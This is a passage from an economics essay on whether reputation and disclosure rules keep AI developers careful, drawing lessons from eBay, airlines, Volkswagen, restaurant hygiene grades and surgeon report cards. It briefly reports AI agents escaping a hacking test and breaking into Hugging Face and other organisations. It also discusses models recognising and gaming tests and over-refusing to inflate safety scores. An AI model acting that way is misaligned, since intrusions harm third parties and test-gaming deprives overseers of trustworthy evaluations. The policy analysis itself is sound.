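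Suppose publishing proof costs 200. The safe firm publishes voluntarily and is left with about 1,206, still less than its less safe competitor, which does not publish. If both must publish, the less safe firm also pays 200 and is left with 1,025, so investing in safety becomes worthwhile. Compulsory disclosure can therefore help even if buyers could have worked out the same information from prices.

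Heavy liability reverses this. The safer product is then cheaper to supply once damages are counted, so a firm profits from safety under either disclosure rule. Daughety and Reinganum find that disclosure can harm buyers in this case, because it lets the firm raise a price it had kept low to show that its product was safe. They add that voluntary disclosure is less likely when some buyers stubbornly assume a product is safe, since both kinds of firm then earn more.

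Prices don't reliably indicate how safe AI models are because they also vary with computing costs. Daughety and Reinganum acknowledge that the penalty they find for being safe can disappear if buyers eventually learn how safe the product is. Buyers are less likely to learn this when harms are rare, so the case in which safety is unprofitable is still relevant.

### A duty to test as well as disclose

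Polinsky and Shavell observe that a duty to disclose would have no drawback if the government could perfectly control how much firms test. In the constructed example, a firm that had to test could no longer gain by remaining ignorant. It would learn whether its product was dangerous and, if so, repair it for 15 because the price would rise by 40.

A duty to test can help even without full disclosure. Golding gives an example, restated here in dollars. A firm's product is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $64. For an extra $1, the firm can use a better process that never produces anything worth less than $32, which raises the average from $32 to $48. A test costs $13 and gives a clear answer three times out of four. Improving without testing doesn't raise the price, because buyers can't see the improvement. Improving and testing costs $14 but raises the expected price by only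 $12, because a quarter of the tests are inconclusive. Firms therefore do neither, although doing both would add $16 of value for $14.

If every firm has to test, each spends the $13 whether or not it improves, so improving becomes worthwhile. Society gains $2 a product, even though firms can still describe a bad result as inconclusive. If the test cost $16, society would lose $1 a product. Golding concluded that governments should weigh these costs carefully, since some firms already test too much in order to prove that they are above average.

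Ghislandi and Kuhn (2016), in *Asymmetric information in the regulation of the access to markets*, studied a stronger rule, which requires drug companies to put a new product through a clinical trial before selling it. Outsiders cannot see how hard a company worked on the drug. In the paper's simulations, companies work harder under compulsory trials if the trials are good enough at detecting poor drugs. The trials make the most difference when the market is unlikely to discover a drug's quality later. Similarly, customers seldom trace rare AI harms to a particular model, so a good test before release may strengthen developers' incentive to prevent these harms more than their incentive to prevent everyday faults.

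However, Ghislandi and Kuhn also assume that a company with a poor drug can pay to manipulate the trial. They mention Volkswagen, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced the car's emissions during them. An AI developer could similarly train a model on material close to the published tests. The model may also recognise a test and behave better during it without anyone intending that. A compulsory test that a careless developer can easily pass would add cost without giving anyone a reason to be careful.

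### Harm to people who are not customers

A test result affects a firm's revenue only if buyers care about it. Suppose, in the constructed example, that half of the harm falls on outsiders and buyers ignore that half. Repair prevents 40 of harm but raises the price by only 20. Under a duty to disclose, the firm's gain from testing falls from 12.5 to 2.5, although testing is still worth 12.5 to society. Voluntary disclosure happens to give the right incentive here: if buyers assume that a firm that publishes nothing has failed the test, the firm gains 12.5 from testing. If three-quarters of the harm falls on outsiders, repair raises the price by only 10 but costs 15, so a firm that must test and publish will publish a bad result and sell the product unrepaired.

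Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine this problem for an AI developer that can first offer its model to a small group of users (beta testing) to measure the harm it does to others. The developer suffers from the harm like everybody else but ignores other people's losses. Suppose that each licence is worth 100 to its buyer and does expected harm of 1 to the developer and to each of a thousand households, for a total harm of 1,001. The developer compares 100 with its own loss of 1 and releases the model to everyone without a trial, while a planner who counted everybody's losses would try it on a few people first.

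Guerreiro and colleagues found that requiring a regulator's approval was not enough, because developers still had an incentive to build systems that were too risky. Making developers pay for all harm was enough if they could always pay. If they could not, combining liability with compulsory testing for harm to others came close to the best outcome, provided that testing was cheap.

In a later version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) added disagreement about risk. A developer that believes its AI model is harmless does not expect to pay damages, so liability does not make it careful. The regulator could correct for the developer's optimism with a tax on expected harm, but only if it knew what the developer believed. If it asked, the developer would pretend to be pessimistic, because pessimists would pay less. Under the best policy in their model, the regulator first either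 allows release or limits it to a test group, then uses the results to decide whether the AI model can go on general sale or must be withdrawn.

This works because the regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs. But the model assumes that testing produces a public signal, which in practice would require a disclosure rule. It also assumes that the regulator's estimate of the risk is correct.

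In the newest version of their paper, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) write that when they first presented the work, people often found it implausible that firms would limit a release to learn about its risks to society. They point to Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, under which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group. This example shows that a developer may hold a model back without a law requiring it, as the paper predicts will sometimes happen, but not that developers do so often enough.

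### When a record of passes makes a firm careless

Even a complete and honest set of results may not keep a trusted firm careful. The economists Moav and Neeman found that more precise public information about a firm's performance strengthens its incentive to work only up to a point. Beyond that point, firms with many passes rely on their record instead of working, and firms with one failure stop trying.

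A simplified calculation, which is not their model, shows why. Suppose customers initially think a firm is equally likely to be competent or inept. A competent firm that takes care passes each test unless the verdict is wrong. An inept firm, or a competent one that takes no care, passes only if the verdict is wrong. The table shows how much taking care over its next release raises a competent firm's expected reputation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

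| Chance of a wrong verdict | Firm with no record | Firm that has passed three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.029 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.049 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.033 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.0001 |

A newcomer always has more reason to take care when tests are more accurate. For a firm that has passed three tests, greater accuracy adds to this incentive only until the error rate falls to about 30 per cent. Below that rate, customers are so sure of the firm that they would blame a failure on the test.

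A failure can have just as lasting an effect. If careful work fails one time in a hundred and careless work fails half the time, one failure lowers a newcomer's reputation from 0.50 to about 0.02. Passing the next test raises it only to about 0.04, so the firm has little reason to work carefully.

Customers could avoid both problems by judging each new model on its own results alone. The developer would then always be like the firm with no record, and accurate tests would always strengthen its incentive to invest. Customers are more likely to do this if the rules require new results for every model, in a form that allows comparison between developers. A general certificate for the company would make this less likely, because it would add to a reputation that is already hard to damage.

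### Passes as good news

Published results could also change the kind of news customers receive. AI safety seems to fit bad-news learning, in which customers learn mainly from failures and trusted firms have the most to lose. If customers came to rely on published passes, they would learn more from successes, and the market would move towards good-news learning, in which trusted firms stop investing. This is an inference from Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's results, and nobody appears to have tested it on AI developers.

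The effect of compulsory disclosure on the incentive to invest would depend on how hard the test was. Suppose that careful developers pass an easy test 99 per cent of the time and careless ones pass it 80 per cent of the time. Passing reveals little, but failing is damaging. If careful developers pass a hard test 30 per cent of the time and careless ones only 1 per cent, passing is impressive and failing is normal. For a developer with a reputation of 0.90, taking care raises expected reputation by about 0.12 under the easy test and about 0.04 under the hard one. For a developer with a reputation of 0.10, it raises expected reputation by about 0.02 under the easy test and about 0.20 under the hard one.

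A regulator that wants to keep established developers careful would therefore do better to require a basic test that only careless firms fail. A hard test would mainly motivate developers that are not yet trusted. Voluntary disclosure tends to favour hard tests, since developers advertise their most impressive passes. A compulsory rule that also covered failures would reveal some of the bad results that voluntary disclosure leaves out.

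### What the tests leave out

Developers also have to decide which risks to spend money on, and a testing rule covers only some of them. Polinsky and Shavell give examples of such narrow rules. American bicycle makers must test whether the brakes stop a 150-pound rider, but not a heavier one, and need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame of a certain intensity for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous.

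Suppose a developer must publish how well its model resists requests for help with cyberattacks, but not how the model behaves when it runs unsupervised for days. Only work on resisting these requests would then improve the results that customers see. If the safety budget is fixed, the developer has a reason to move staff to that work from work on unsupervised behaviour. The published results would improve even if the model became more dangerous overall. Delaney and his co-authors noticed that some kinds of safety work improve a company's reputation more than others, and a disclosure rule could widen the difference.

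The shift does less damage if the same work reduces both risks, or if the rule leads the developer to increase its safety budget. A regulator could also leave some tests unannounced, so that a developer could not tell which risks to neglect. But unannounced tests are harder to compare across developers, and they would have to come from someone other than the developer.

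## What do online sellers, airlines, restaurants and hospitals show?

Economists have measured what changed in Los Angeles when customers could first see the results of restaurant inspections, which are done by outsiders who often arrive unannounced. Other economists have followed sellers that already had a good reputation to see whether they kept deserving it. None of these studies concerned AI, so their weight depends on how closely each market resembles the AI industry.

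### Sellers on eBay

On eBay, an online marketplace, buyers rate a seller after a sale and later buyers can read the ratings. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) assembled a panel of eBay sellers' histories and compared the same sellers before and after their first bad rating. Sales grew by 5 per cent a week on average before that rating and shrank by 8 per cent a week after it. If both rates lasted ten weeks, a seller who began with 100 sales a week would reach 163 with a clean record but fall to 43 after a bad rating.

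That is a much harsher penalty than the trusted developer suffered in the earlier Bayesian example. One reason may be that careful sellers hardly ever receive a complaint, so even one is strong evidence of carelessness. Another may be that buyers can get the same camera from someone else on the site, so they lose nothing by avoiding the seller with the complaint, much as in Hörner's model.

Further complaints arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and did much less damage. The smaller damage could explain the faster arrival, because once the first complaint has driven buyers away, the seller has less reason to prevent another. Sellers with clean records would then take more care than sellers with damaged ones, as Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn predicted for markets where buyers learn from bad news. But a buyer who sees one complaint may also be readier to make another, and a seller with an unreliable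 supplier may collect several complaints in a row without having changed anything. The faster arrival therefore suggests but does not prove that sellers reduced their effort.

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers received bad ratings at a higher rate just before leaving eBay than over their whole time on the site. This looks like Klein and Leffler's last-period problem, in which sellers cheat because they plan to leave, but a run of bad ratings might instead have persuaded them to leave. If the first reading is right, sellers sometimes take advantage of a good reputation because they are leaving, rather than because they feel secure.

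An eBay buyer who receives a broken camera knows it at once, bears the loss and can tell everybody. A programmer whose AI model writes code that doesn't run is in a similar position, so the eBay results suggest that developers have strong reasons to keep everyday reliability high. The results provide little evidence about harms that affect only one customer in thousands. Businesses that have built software around one developer's model also can't switch as quickly as eBay buyers, who can leave within a week. AI developers may be easier to discipline than eBay sellers in one respect, because a large company can't start again under another name as a disgraced seller can.

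### Airlines

Airlines come closer to the AI case because accidents are rare and passengers can't judge maintenance. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and asked whether they became less safe when they earned less. That differs from asking whether they became less safe when passengers trusted them, but the two questions are related through the quality premium, which depends on a firm's future margins.

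Rose modelled the number of accidents an airline should expect in a year as

expected accidents = *D* × exp(*βm* + other factors),

where *D* is the number of departures in thousands, *m* is the previous year's operating margin and *β* measures how strongly the margin matters. The other factors included the length of flights, the share of international flights and the year. She used the previous year's margin because an accident is expensive and would lower the margin for the year in which it happened.

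A rise of 7.6 percentage points in the margin went with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own average over the years. That counts against the idea that profits and safety are linked only because some airlines have good managers who deliver both.

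Passengers could hardly have noticed the difference. An airline with 200,000 departures a year would expect about 0.68 accidents a year at the higher rate and 0.63 at the lower one, or about one fewer accident every twenty years.

The link between profit and safety came mainly from the smaller airlines. Among those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, a fall of ten percentage points in profit margin went with roughly 23 to 32 per cent more accidents. Among the six largest, including American, Delta and United, Rose found no clear effect. Accidents were too rare to establish that the groups differed, so she also examined less serious incidents at 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986, and these showed a clear difference. Each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3 per cent fewer at medium-sized ones. Among large airlines,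 the more profitable ones reported more incidents.

Incident reports are weaker evidence than accidents because a conscientious airline may report more incidents. International flights had almost no reported incidents, which Rose suspected was partly because some went unreported. She suggested that the largest airlines might differ because they could borrow more easily in bad years and because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American safety regulator, may have watched them more closely.

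Rose's results also include some indirect evidence on established firms. She measured each airline's experience by the total miles it had flown since 1954. Experience had almost no effect on accidents overall, and more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents and far fewer reported incidents. These results don't suggest that a long record breeds complacency, but experience also makes crews and mechanics better at their jobs, which could mask some complacency. Miles flown are only a rough measure of passengers' trust.

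A later study found a less simple link between money and safety. *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* (BYU News) describes research by Madsen, of Brigham Young University, on 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. For every 10 per cent an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, an accident was 7 per cent less likely. Airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, and least safe when they were close to their goal. Madsen doubted that anybody consciously decides to trade safety for a financial target. Still, a manager who is just short of a target can reach it by making small cuts, which are unnecessary for a manager far above the target and not enough for one far below it.

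Rose and Madsen disagree about airlines in serious financial trouble, perhaps because Rose looked at the level of profit and Madsen at its distance from a goal. Neither found that financially comfortable airlines became careless. If the airline pattern also holds for AI developers, they would be most tempted to cut testing when a release date or revenue target is just within reach.

Airline safety is hard to credit to reputation because the FAA sets minimum standards for all airlines and federal investigators examine accidents. The investigators trace most accidents to causes that the airline controls or influences, so passengers usually learn eventually whether the airline was at fault. An airline also loses its own aircraft and crew in a crash, whereas an AI developer may lose nothing directly when a criminal misuses its model.

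### Trusted names that cheated

Volkswagen was one of the best-known names in the car industry when regulators exposed its cheating on diesel emissions tests in 2015. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) used the scandal as a natural experiment, comparing demand for different carmakers before and after the news. Consumers valued cars from the other German manufacturers $2,057 less on average, and those manufacturers' annual sales fell by 34.6 per cent.

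The extra pollution harmed everyone who breathed the air, and drivers suffered no more than anyone else. Buyers still reacted, perhaps because they disliked the deceit or worried about the cars' resale value. Buyers can therefore sometimes punish a firm for harming third parties by damaging its reputation and sales, provided somebody proves the harm and the news reports it. University researchers supplied much of the proof by measuring the cars' emissions on real roads, after the official laboratory test had found nothing for years.

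In the Chinese dairy scandal of 2008, suppliers also cheated a test. They added melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk because the usual test measured nitrogen as a proxy for protein, and melamine is rich in nitrogen. Tens of thousands of children ended up in hospital. Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, combined export records for individual firms with official inspection reports. The export revenue of firms with contaminated products fell by 84 per cent relative to the national industrial trend. The fall for firms without contaminated products was 64 per cent as large, which would be about 54 per cent.

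Firms that government inspectors had cleared did no better with foreign buyers than firms the inspectors had never visited. The spillover was smaller in countries where people knew more about who had been involved, and larger for new firms than for established ones. The last result is what Bayes' rule would predict, since established firms have longer records.

Reputation is a weaker deterrent when a scandal also hurts firms that did nothing wrong. On these figures, if a scandal is going to strike the industry whatever one firm does, a firm that has cut corners loses 84 per cent of its export revenue and a careful firm loses about 54 per cent, so taking care saves only 30 points. AI developers could face a similar problem if the public thinks of "AI" as one product. The spillover would shrink if customers could tell which developer was responsible. This is a reason to give them reliable information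 before an accident, when they may still believe it.

Neither scandal shows how often trusted firms cheat, because researchers study the firms that were caught, and a firm that looks clean may be careful or may have cheated undetected. The scandals do show that the prospect of a large loss from exposure isn't enough by itself to prevent cheating, since firms that could get past the official test had reason to think they were unlikely to be caught.

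### Restaurants that share a name

Restaurants in a chain also share one reputation, and the temptation to exploit it is easier to measure there. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep their kitchens clean. But franchised branches, whose local owners pay to use the chain's name, tended to free-ride on its reputation. A local owner who cleans less keeps all the savings, but if an outbreak then costs a chain of a hundred branches a million dollars in lost sales, spread evenly, the owner of one branch loses only ten thousand.

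Jin and Leslie also found that reputation worked differently between districts, depending on how many customers came back. This applied to independent restaurants as well as chains, and it fits the premium condition.

The franchise result may be the clearest evidence from these industries that a good reputation can make a business less careful. This happens because the person who decides how much to clean doesn't own the whole reputation. AI companies have similar divisions. A product manager may have a launch deadline to meet, while the developer's reputation covers every product, and a business that builds a service on the developer's model may carelessly damage that reputation. Carelessness of this kind can occur even if bad news would still change customers' opinion of the firm.

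### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Even restaurants that had good reason to be clean could have been cleaner, and a rule in Los Angeles County provided a test of whether disclosure would help. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a grade card from their health inspection in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors had already been visiting restaurants for years, about twice a year each and mostly at random times, so the rule changed only what customers could see.

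Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used every restaurant inspection result in Los Angeles County from 1996 to 1998, quarterly revenue from sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants, and monthly hospital admissions for all of California. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 out of 100. Jin and Leslie attributed roughly four of those fifteen points, an increase of about 5 per cent, to the county's hygiene grade cards.

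Before hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. With the cards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. Customers had evidently already cared about hygiene but had no way to act on that concern.

Scores might have risen only because inspectors had become more generous, knowing that a B would now cost an owner money, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital records. They estimated that the grade cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent, more than customers' moves from dirty restaurants to clean ones could explain. They concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

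For sixteen years this was the standard example of a disclosure rule that worked. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the hospital result with more admissions data and new figures on illnesses that doctors must report, and found that it did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before the cards were introduced, and illness fell sharply in 1998 across the region, including in counties that had not changed their grading.

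A simple example shows how that could mislead. Suppose an outbreak raises monthly admissions from 100 to 125 in Los Angeles and the neighbouring counties, then ends just as the cards appear. Admissions in Los Angeles fall by 20 per cent even if the cards do nothing. Comparing Los Angeles with Northern California, which had no outbreak, would make the cards appear to cause the whole fall, but comparing it with a neighbouring county would show that they had no effect.

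In an earlier version of the work, Ho and colleagues also objected that the original analysis left out the most common foodborne germ after salmonella and set up its comparison incorrectly. They also argued that a few outbreaks account for the great majority of hospital admissions, so a study of only a few years will often find an effect where there is none. They added that better designs could not detect even a substantial effect. The data therefore do not show that the cards failed to prevent illness, either.

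Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title. They showed that foodborne admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. The fall was pronounced relative to central and northern counties but statistically insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The two sides thus agree on much of the pattern but interpret it differently. The cards could have improved kitchens in neighbouring counties too, for instance if chains applied one standard throughout the region, which would make those counties a poor comparison. But the end of an outbreak explains the same drop without that assumption.

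The dispute over hospital admissions doesn't affect the revenue result, but the inspection scores are now harder to interpret. The Transparency Policy Project, which reviews disclosure rules, notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. Daniel Ho's earlier paper *Fudging the nudge* described grade inflation in San Diego, where nearly every restaurant did well and a grade therefore gave customers little information. It also described inconsistent scoring in New York, where similar kitchens could receive different marks. Inspectors have to face the owners whose income their grades affect, and that pressure may soften the marking even without a bribe or a threat.

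### Did the rule have to be compulsory?

Cities within Los Angeles County could decide whether to adopt the display rule. Inspectors issued cards everywhere, but restaurant owners in cities that had not yet adopted the rule could choose not to display them. Jin and Leslie could therefore compare compulsory and voluntary disclosure of the same information. Hygiene improved more where display was compulsory, and the difference was statistically significant but very small.

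The unraveling argument would predict such a small difference, but Jin and Leslie also gave an explanation that does not depend on it. Most of the cities adopted the rule within the year, so restaurants may have cleaned up because they expected to have to display their cards soon.

*Incomplete Disclosure* reports evidence against unraveling from another voluntary grading scheme, in which many of the best restaurants did not display their grades. Weaker A restaurants and stronger B restaurants displayed theirs to stand out from the rest, while better A restaurants often did not, perhaps to signal that they had no need to. Similarly, the most trusted AI developer might publish the least because customers would read its silence as confidence. In that case, the established firm would disclose only if a rule required it to.

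Businesses have also opposed disclosure rules more strongly than the unraveling argument would predict. Hotz and Xiao (2005), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, report that in 1976 American car dealers lobbied successfully against a federal rule on inspecting used cars, that the national restaurant association opposed the Los Angeles cards, and that in 2000 hospitals' representatives opposed a plan to make hospitals report fatal and other serious errors. If customers already assumed the worst about firms that disclosed nothing, these groups would have had little reason to object.

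Hotz and Xiao suggest that even a firm with a better product may prefer that customers not know it is better. Suppose two shops each sell mainly to the people who live nearest. If customers learn that one shop's product is better, some become willing to travel for it, and the other shop must cut its price to keep them. The resulting price war can leave both shops worse off, so the better shop may stay quiet even when publishing is free. This depends on how customers' tastes vary, and it is less likely where switching is hard, as it is with AI agents.

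### Surgeons' report cards

Heart surgery provides the strongest warning about disclosure. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those in other states, before and after the reports appeared.

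Dranove and his co-authors could not rely only on patients who had the operation, because surgeons choose whom to operate on. If surgeons had begun to turn away the sickest patients, death rates after surgery would have fallen even if no surgeon had improved. So they also followed people who had heart attacks, whether or not they later had surgery, because surgeons do not choose who has a heart attack. They found that surgeons and hospitals did avoid sicker patients. The reports also led patients to hospitals better suited to them. On balance, however, the reports led to more spending on treatment and worse health, especially for sicker patients, and the researchers concluded that the reports had done harm, at least in the short run.

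Adjusting for risk should have removed the reason to avoid sick patients, but the adjustment can use only what is in the records. Suppose two patients each have a 5 per cent chance of dying in the operation according to their records, but the surgeon examines them and judges that the real chances are 2 per cent and 8 per cent. If the surgeon refuses the second patient, the surgeon's death rate is 2 per cent against an expected 5, which looks two and a half times as good as expected. If the refused patient has a 12 per cent chance of dying without surgery, the refusal raises that patient's risk of death by four percentage points.

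An AI developer can similarly improve a safety score by making its model refuse more requests. A model that declines every question about viruses will do well on a test of whether it helps to make biological weapons, but it will be useless to a doctor who wants to understand an infection. A regulator could limit this by requiring developers to publish how often their models refuse harmless requests. Laboratory tests of AI models have one advantage over surgeons' scores, because every model can be asked the same questions, while hospitals treat different patients. Regulators would lose this advantage if they compared developers by the number of incidents in actual use, because a developer that serves hospitals and banks faces different risks from one that serves people writing poems.

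### The conditions under which disclosure worked

The industries differ from one another in ways that affect how much they can teach about AI.

| Market | How often failures occur | Who bears the harm | Who checks | How sellers or graders can defeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay sellers | Often enough for one seller to collect several complaints | The buyer | The buyer, after delivery | Sales to friends, a new account |
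| Airlines | About three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s | Passengers, crew and the airline | Federal inspectors and investigators | Accidents are hard to hide, minor incidents are not |
| Diesel cars | On nearly every journey, but invisibly | The public | Regulators, in a laboratory | Software that recognises the test |
| Restaurants | Illness is occasional, and a few outbreaks cause most hospital cases | The customer | County inspectors, mostly unannounced | Lenient or inconsistent marking |
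| Heart surgery | A few deaths in every hundred operations | The patient | The state, from hospital records | Avoidance of sicker patients |
| AI models, for rare harms | Very rarely for each user | Often third parties | Mostly the developer | Training for the test, models that behave differently when tested |

Disclosure changed customers' behavior when they saw the information while choosing. Los Angeles restaurant inspection scores had no effect on revenue for years, until cards in restaurant windows showed them to people deciding where to eat. Hotz and Xiao cite a study by Mathios, which found that the fattiest salad dressings lost a large part of their sales once standard nutrition labels became compulsory on the bottle. By contrast, a child care study cited by Jin and Leslie found no effect on quality from free information about providers, which parents had to go to an agency to get.

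The way hygiene scores were presented affected customers even when the scores themselves were the same. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with the city of San Francisco and Yelp, a website where customers review businesses. Posting the scores on Yelp lowered purchase intentions at restaurants with low scores by 12 per cent relative to the others. A warning message on the pages of the worst restaurants lowered them by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that had carried the warning were less likely to earn another. A system card is closer to the child-care agency example than to the warning, since a customer has to look for it and then understand it. Business customers with technical staff may do that, and reviewers may do it for everyone else.

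Sellers improved when that was the easiest way to get a better score. A restaurant owner can clean a kitchen before the next inspection, and because the inspector may arrive on any day, the simplest way to pass is to keep it clean. A surgeon can't become more skilled within a month but can improve their score right away by refusing high-risk patients. Dairy suppliers passed protein tests by adding melamine to watered-down milk, which was cheaper than supplying undiluted milk. For an AI developer, much depends on whether a test covers enough situations that training a model to pass it takes about as much work as making the model safe.

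Los Angeles restaurants also had to admit inspectors whom they neither chose nor paid, so they couldn't avoid bad results by not testing, as firms can in Polinsky and Shavell's model. The Los Angeles evidence therefore doesn't support an AI disclosure rule without a duty to test. Independent inspectors can still grade leniently, as they did in San Diego, so grades stay useful only if somebody checks the inspectors.

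Diners had another reason to respond to the cards, since they were the ones who would fall ill. Airline passengers and heart patients also bear the risk themselves, but the victims of a serious misuse of AI may never have been customers. The Volkswagen case suggests that buyers may still react to harm done to others. However, those buyers were reacting to a proven fraud, and nobody knows whether a mediocre score on a published test would have the same effect.

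Measuring the effect of such a rule on AI would be even harder. Los Angeles had about twenty thousand restaurants, two inspections a year for each and a hospital record for every serious case, yet economists still can't establish whether fewer people fell ill. An AI regulator would have only a few large developers to compare and would be trying to prevent rarer events. It could learn fairly soon whether disclosure had changed developers' test scores or spending, but might wait many years to learn whether the rule had prevented any harm.

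## Do customers and investors punish an AI developer for safety failures?

AI developers have had too few serious public failures for anyone to measure customers' reactions the way Cabral and Hortacsu did on eBay. The premium condition from Klein and Leffler's theory does show which facts would matter. In that condition, *q* is the chance that somebody discovers a cut to safety and customers then leave over it. We can split it into

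*q* = *n* × *t* × *ℓ*,

where *n* is the chance that the cut leads to a failure that somebody notices, *t* is the chance that they trace the failure to the firm, and *ℓ* is the share of customers who then leave for good. Keep the earlier interest rate of 10 per cent and saving of 20 per unit. If *n* is one half, *t* is four in five and 5 per cent of customers leave, *q* is 0.02 and the premium has to be 100 on a product that costs 100. Even if people noticed and traced every failure, a 5 per cent loss of customers would still require a premium of 40. A failure can be famous and correctly attributed and do little to keep a firm careful.

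In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. Some of them got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. By the end of August OpenAI had published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published its own investigation.

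People noticed this failure and traced it within days, but break-ins are unusually easy to notice and trace. The victim was a technology company that could recognise an intrusion, and OpenAI had records of what its agents had done. Someone who loses money to a fraud that a model helped to write knows about the fraud but has no way of learning that a model was involved. Developers may also notice some dangers late. In a draft prospectus for its share sale, reviewed by Reuters reporters Wang and Soni, Anthropic warned that some unexpected capabilities may come to light only after a released model has caused a serious incident.

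### OpenAI's revenue after the break-in

OpenAI is not a listed company, so most of what the public knows about its sales after July came through the press. The Business Times reported in mid-August that annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion. In late September Axios put it at nearly $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and unaudited numbers. If both are right, sales grew by about three-quarters in six weeks, soon after the incident made the news.

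The $70 billion figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue had come down to $50 billion by 11 November, partly because of different accounting treatment, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same figure for the end of November, unchanged in two months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on one unnamed person for its July to September figure, which is nearly 50 per cent above the previous quarter. Ten billion dollars a quarter is $40 billion a year, so a rate of $50 billion by the end of a fast-growing quarter is believable, but $70 billion is not.

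Subscriber numbers also held up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports about 100 million paying ChatGPT customers, slightly more than in the second quarter. They made up 8.5 per cent of weekly users, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion.

These figures make it very unlikely that customers left en masse, but they don't show that the penalty was zero. The penalty is the difference between what OpenAI earned and what it would have earned if its agents had stayed inside the test. If it would have earned $11 billion, the incident cost it $1 billion in a quarter when revenue grew by half. OpenAI's own forecasts give one guess at what it would have earned, and EconoTimes reported that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below them. But companies miss forecasts for many reasons, and it matters whether OpenAI made these before or after July.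 The figures are consistent with no penalty and with one of several billion dollars a year.

OpenAI's growth doesn't show how customers reacted to the break-in, because too much else changed in the same months. The Straits Times attributed the growth to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate work. Businesses on yearly contracts could not have left by September even if they wanted to. The subscriber total is also net of cancellations, so if two million people cancelled over the break-in and three million signed up for a new model, it would still have risen by a million. According to Blake, more than half of OpenAI's revenue now comes from business customers, so a count of ChatGPT subscribers may miss the customers whose decisions matter most.

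A better test would compare renewal rates for OpenAI's business contracts that expired in June with those that expired in August. If the August rate was lower, and OpenAI's rivals saw no such drop, the difference would be a fair estimate of the penalty. OpenAI could compare the two rates from its own records, but it would have little reason to publish an unfavorable result.

Some costs of a safety failure don't depend on what customers think. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and damaged trust among business customers as ways misbehaving agents could hurt investors in Anthropic. Only the loss of trust depends on reputation. OpenAI paused some training after the summer's incidents and later shelved a release, and the delay would have cost it money even if every customer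 had forgiven the company.

Officials reacted more visibly than customers. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in in September, and on 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, confirmed a probe of the whole industry. Axios reported that the commission's probe began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so only Hawley's inquiry is clearly a response to the attack.

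### Why a customer might stay

The break-in harmed Hugging Face and did nothing to a person who uses ChatGPT to write letters. It also happened in a test, so a customer could reasonably think that it revealed little about the product on sale. Some buyers may even have been impressed, since agents that can break into a company are evidently capable, and capability is what people buy agents for. (That is a guess, but it would explain why a frightening incident and strong sales can go together.)

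In Hörner's model, customers abandon a firm after one failure because its rivals have clean records. Here the most obvious rival had just reported the same kind of failure. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, so a customer who moved there for safety would have gained little.

The customer switching that outsiders can see seems to follow price and performance. Anthropic's revenue grew by around 47 per cent in the third quarter, after growing by more than 140 per cent in the second, while OpenAI's growth sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this happened because customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's new one, though it could also be read as punishment for Anthropic's July disclosure. He also mentions data retention problems with one Anthropic model.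 This is the closest his account comes to customers objecting to a developer's conduct, and it concerns their own data.

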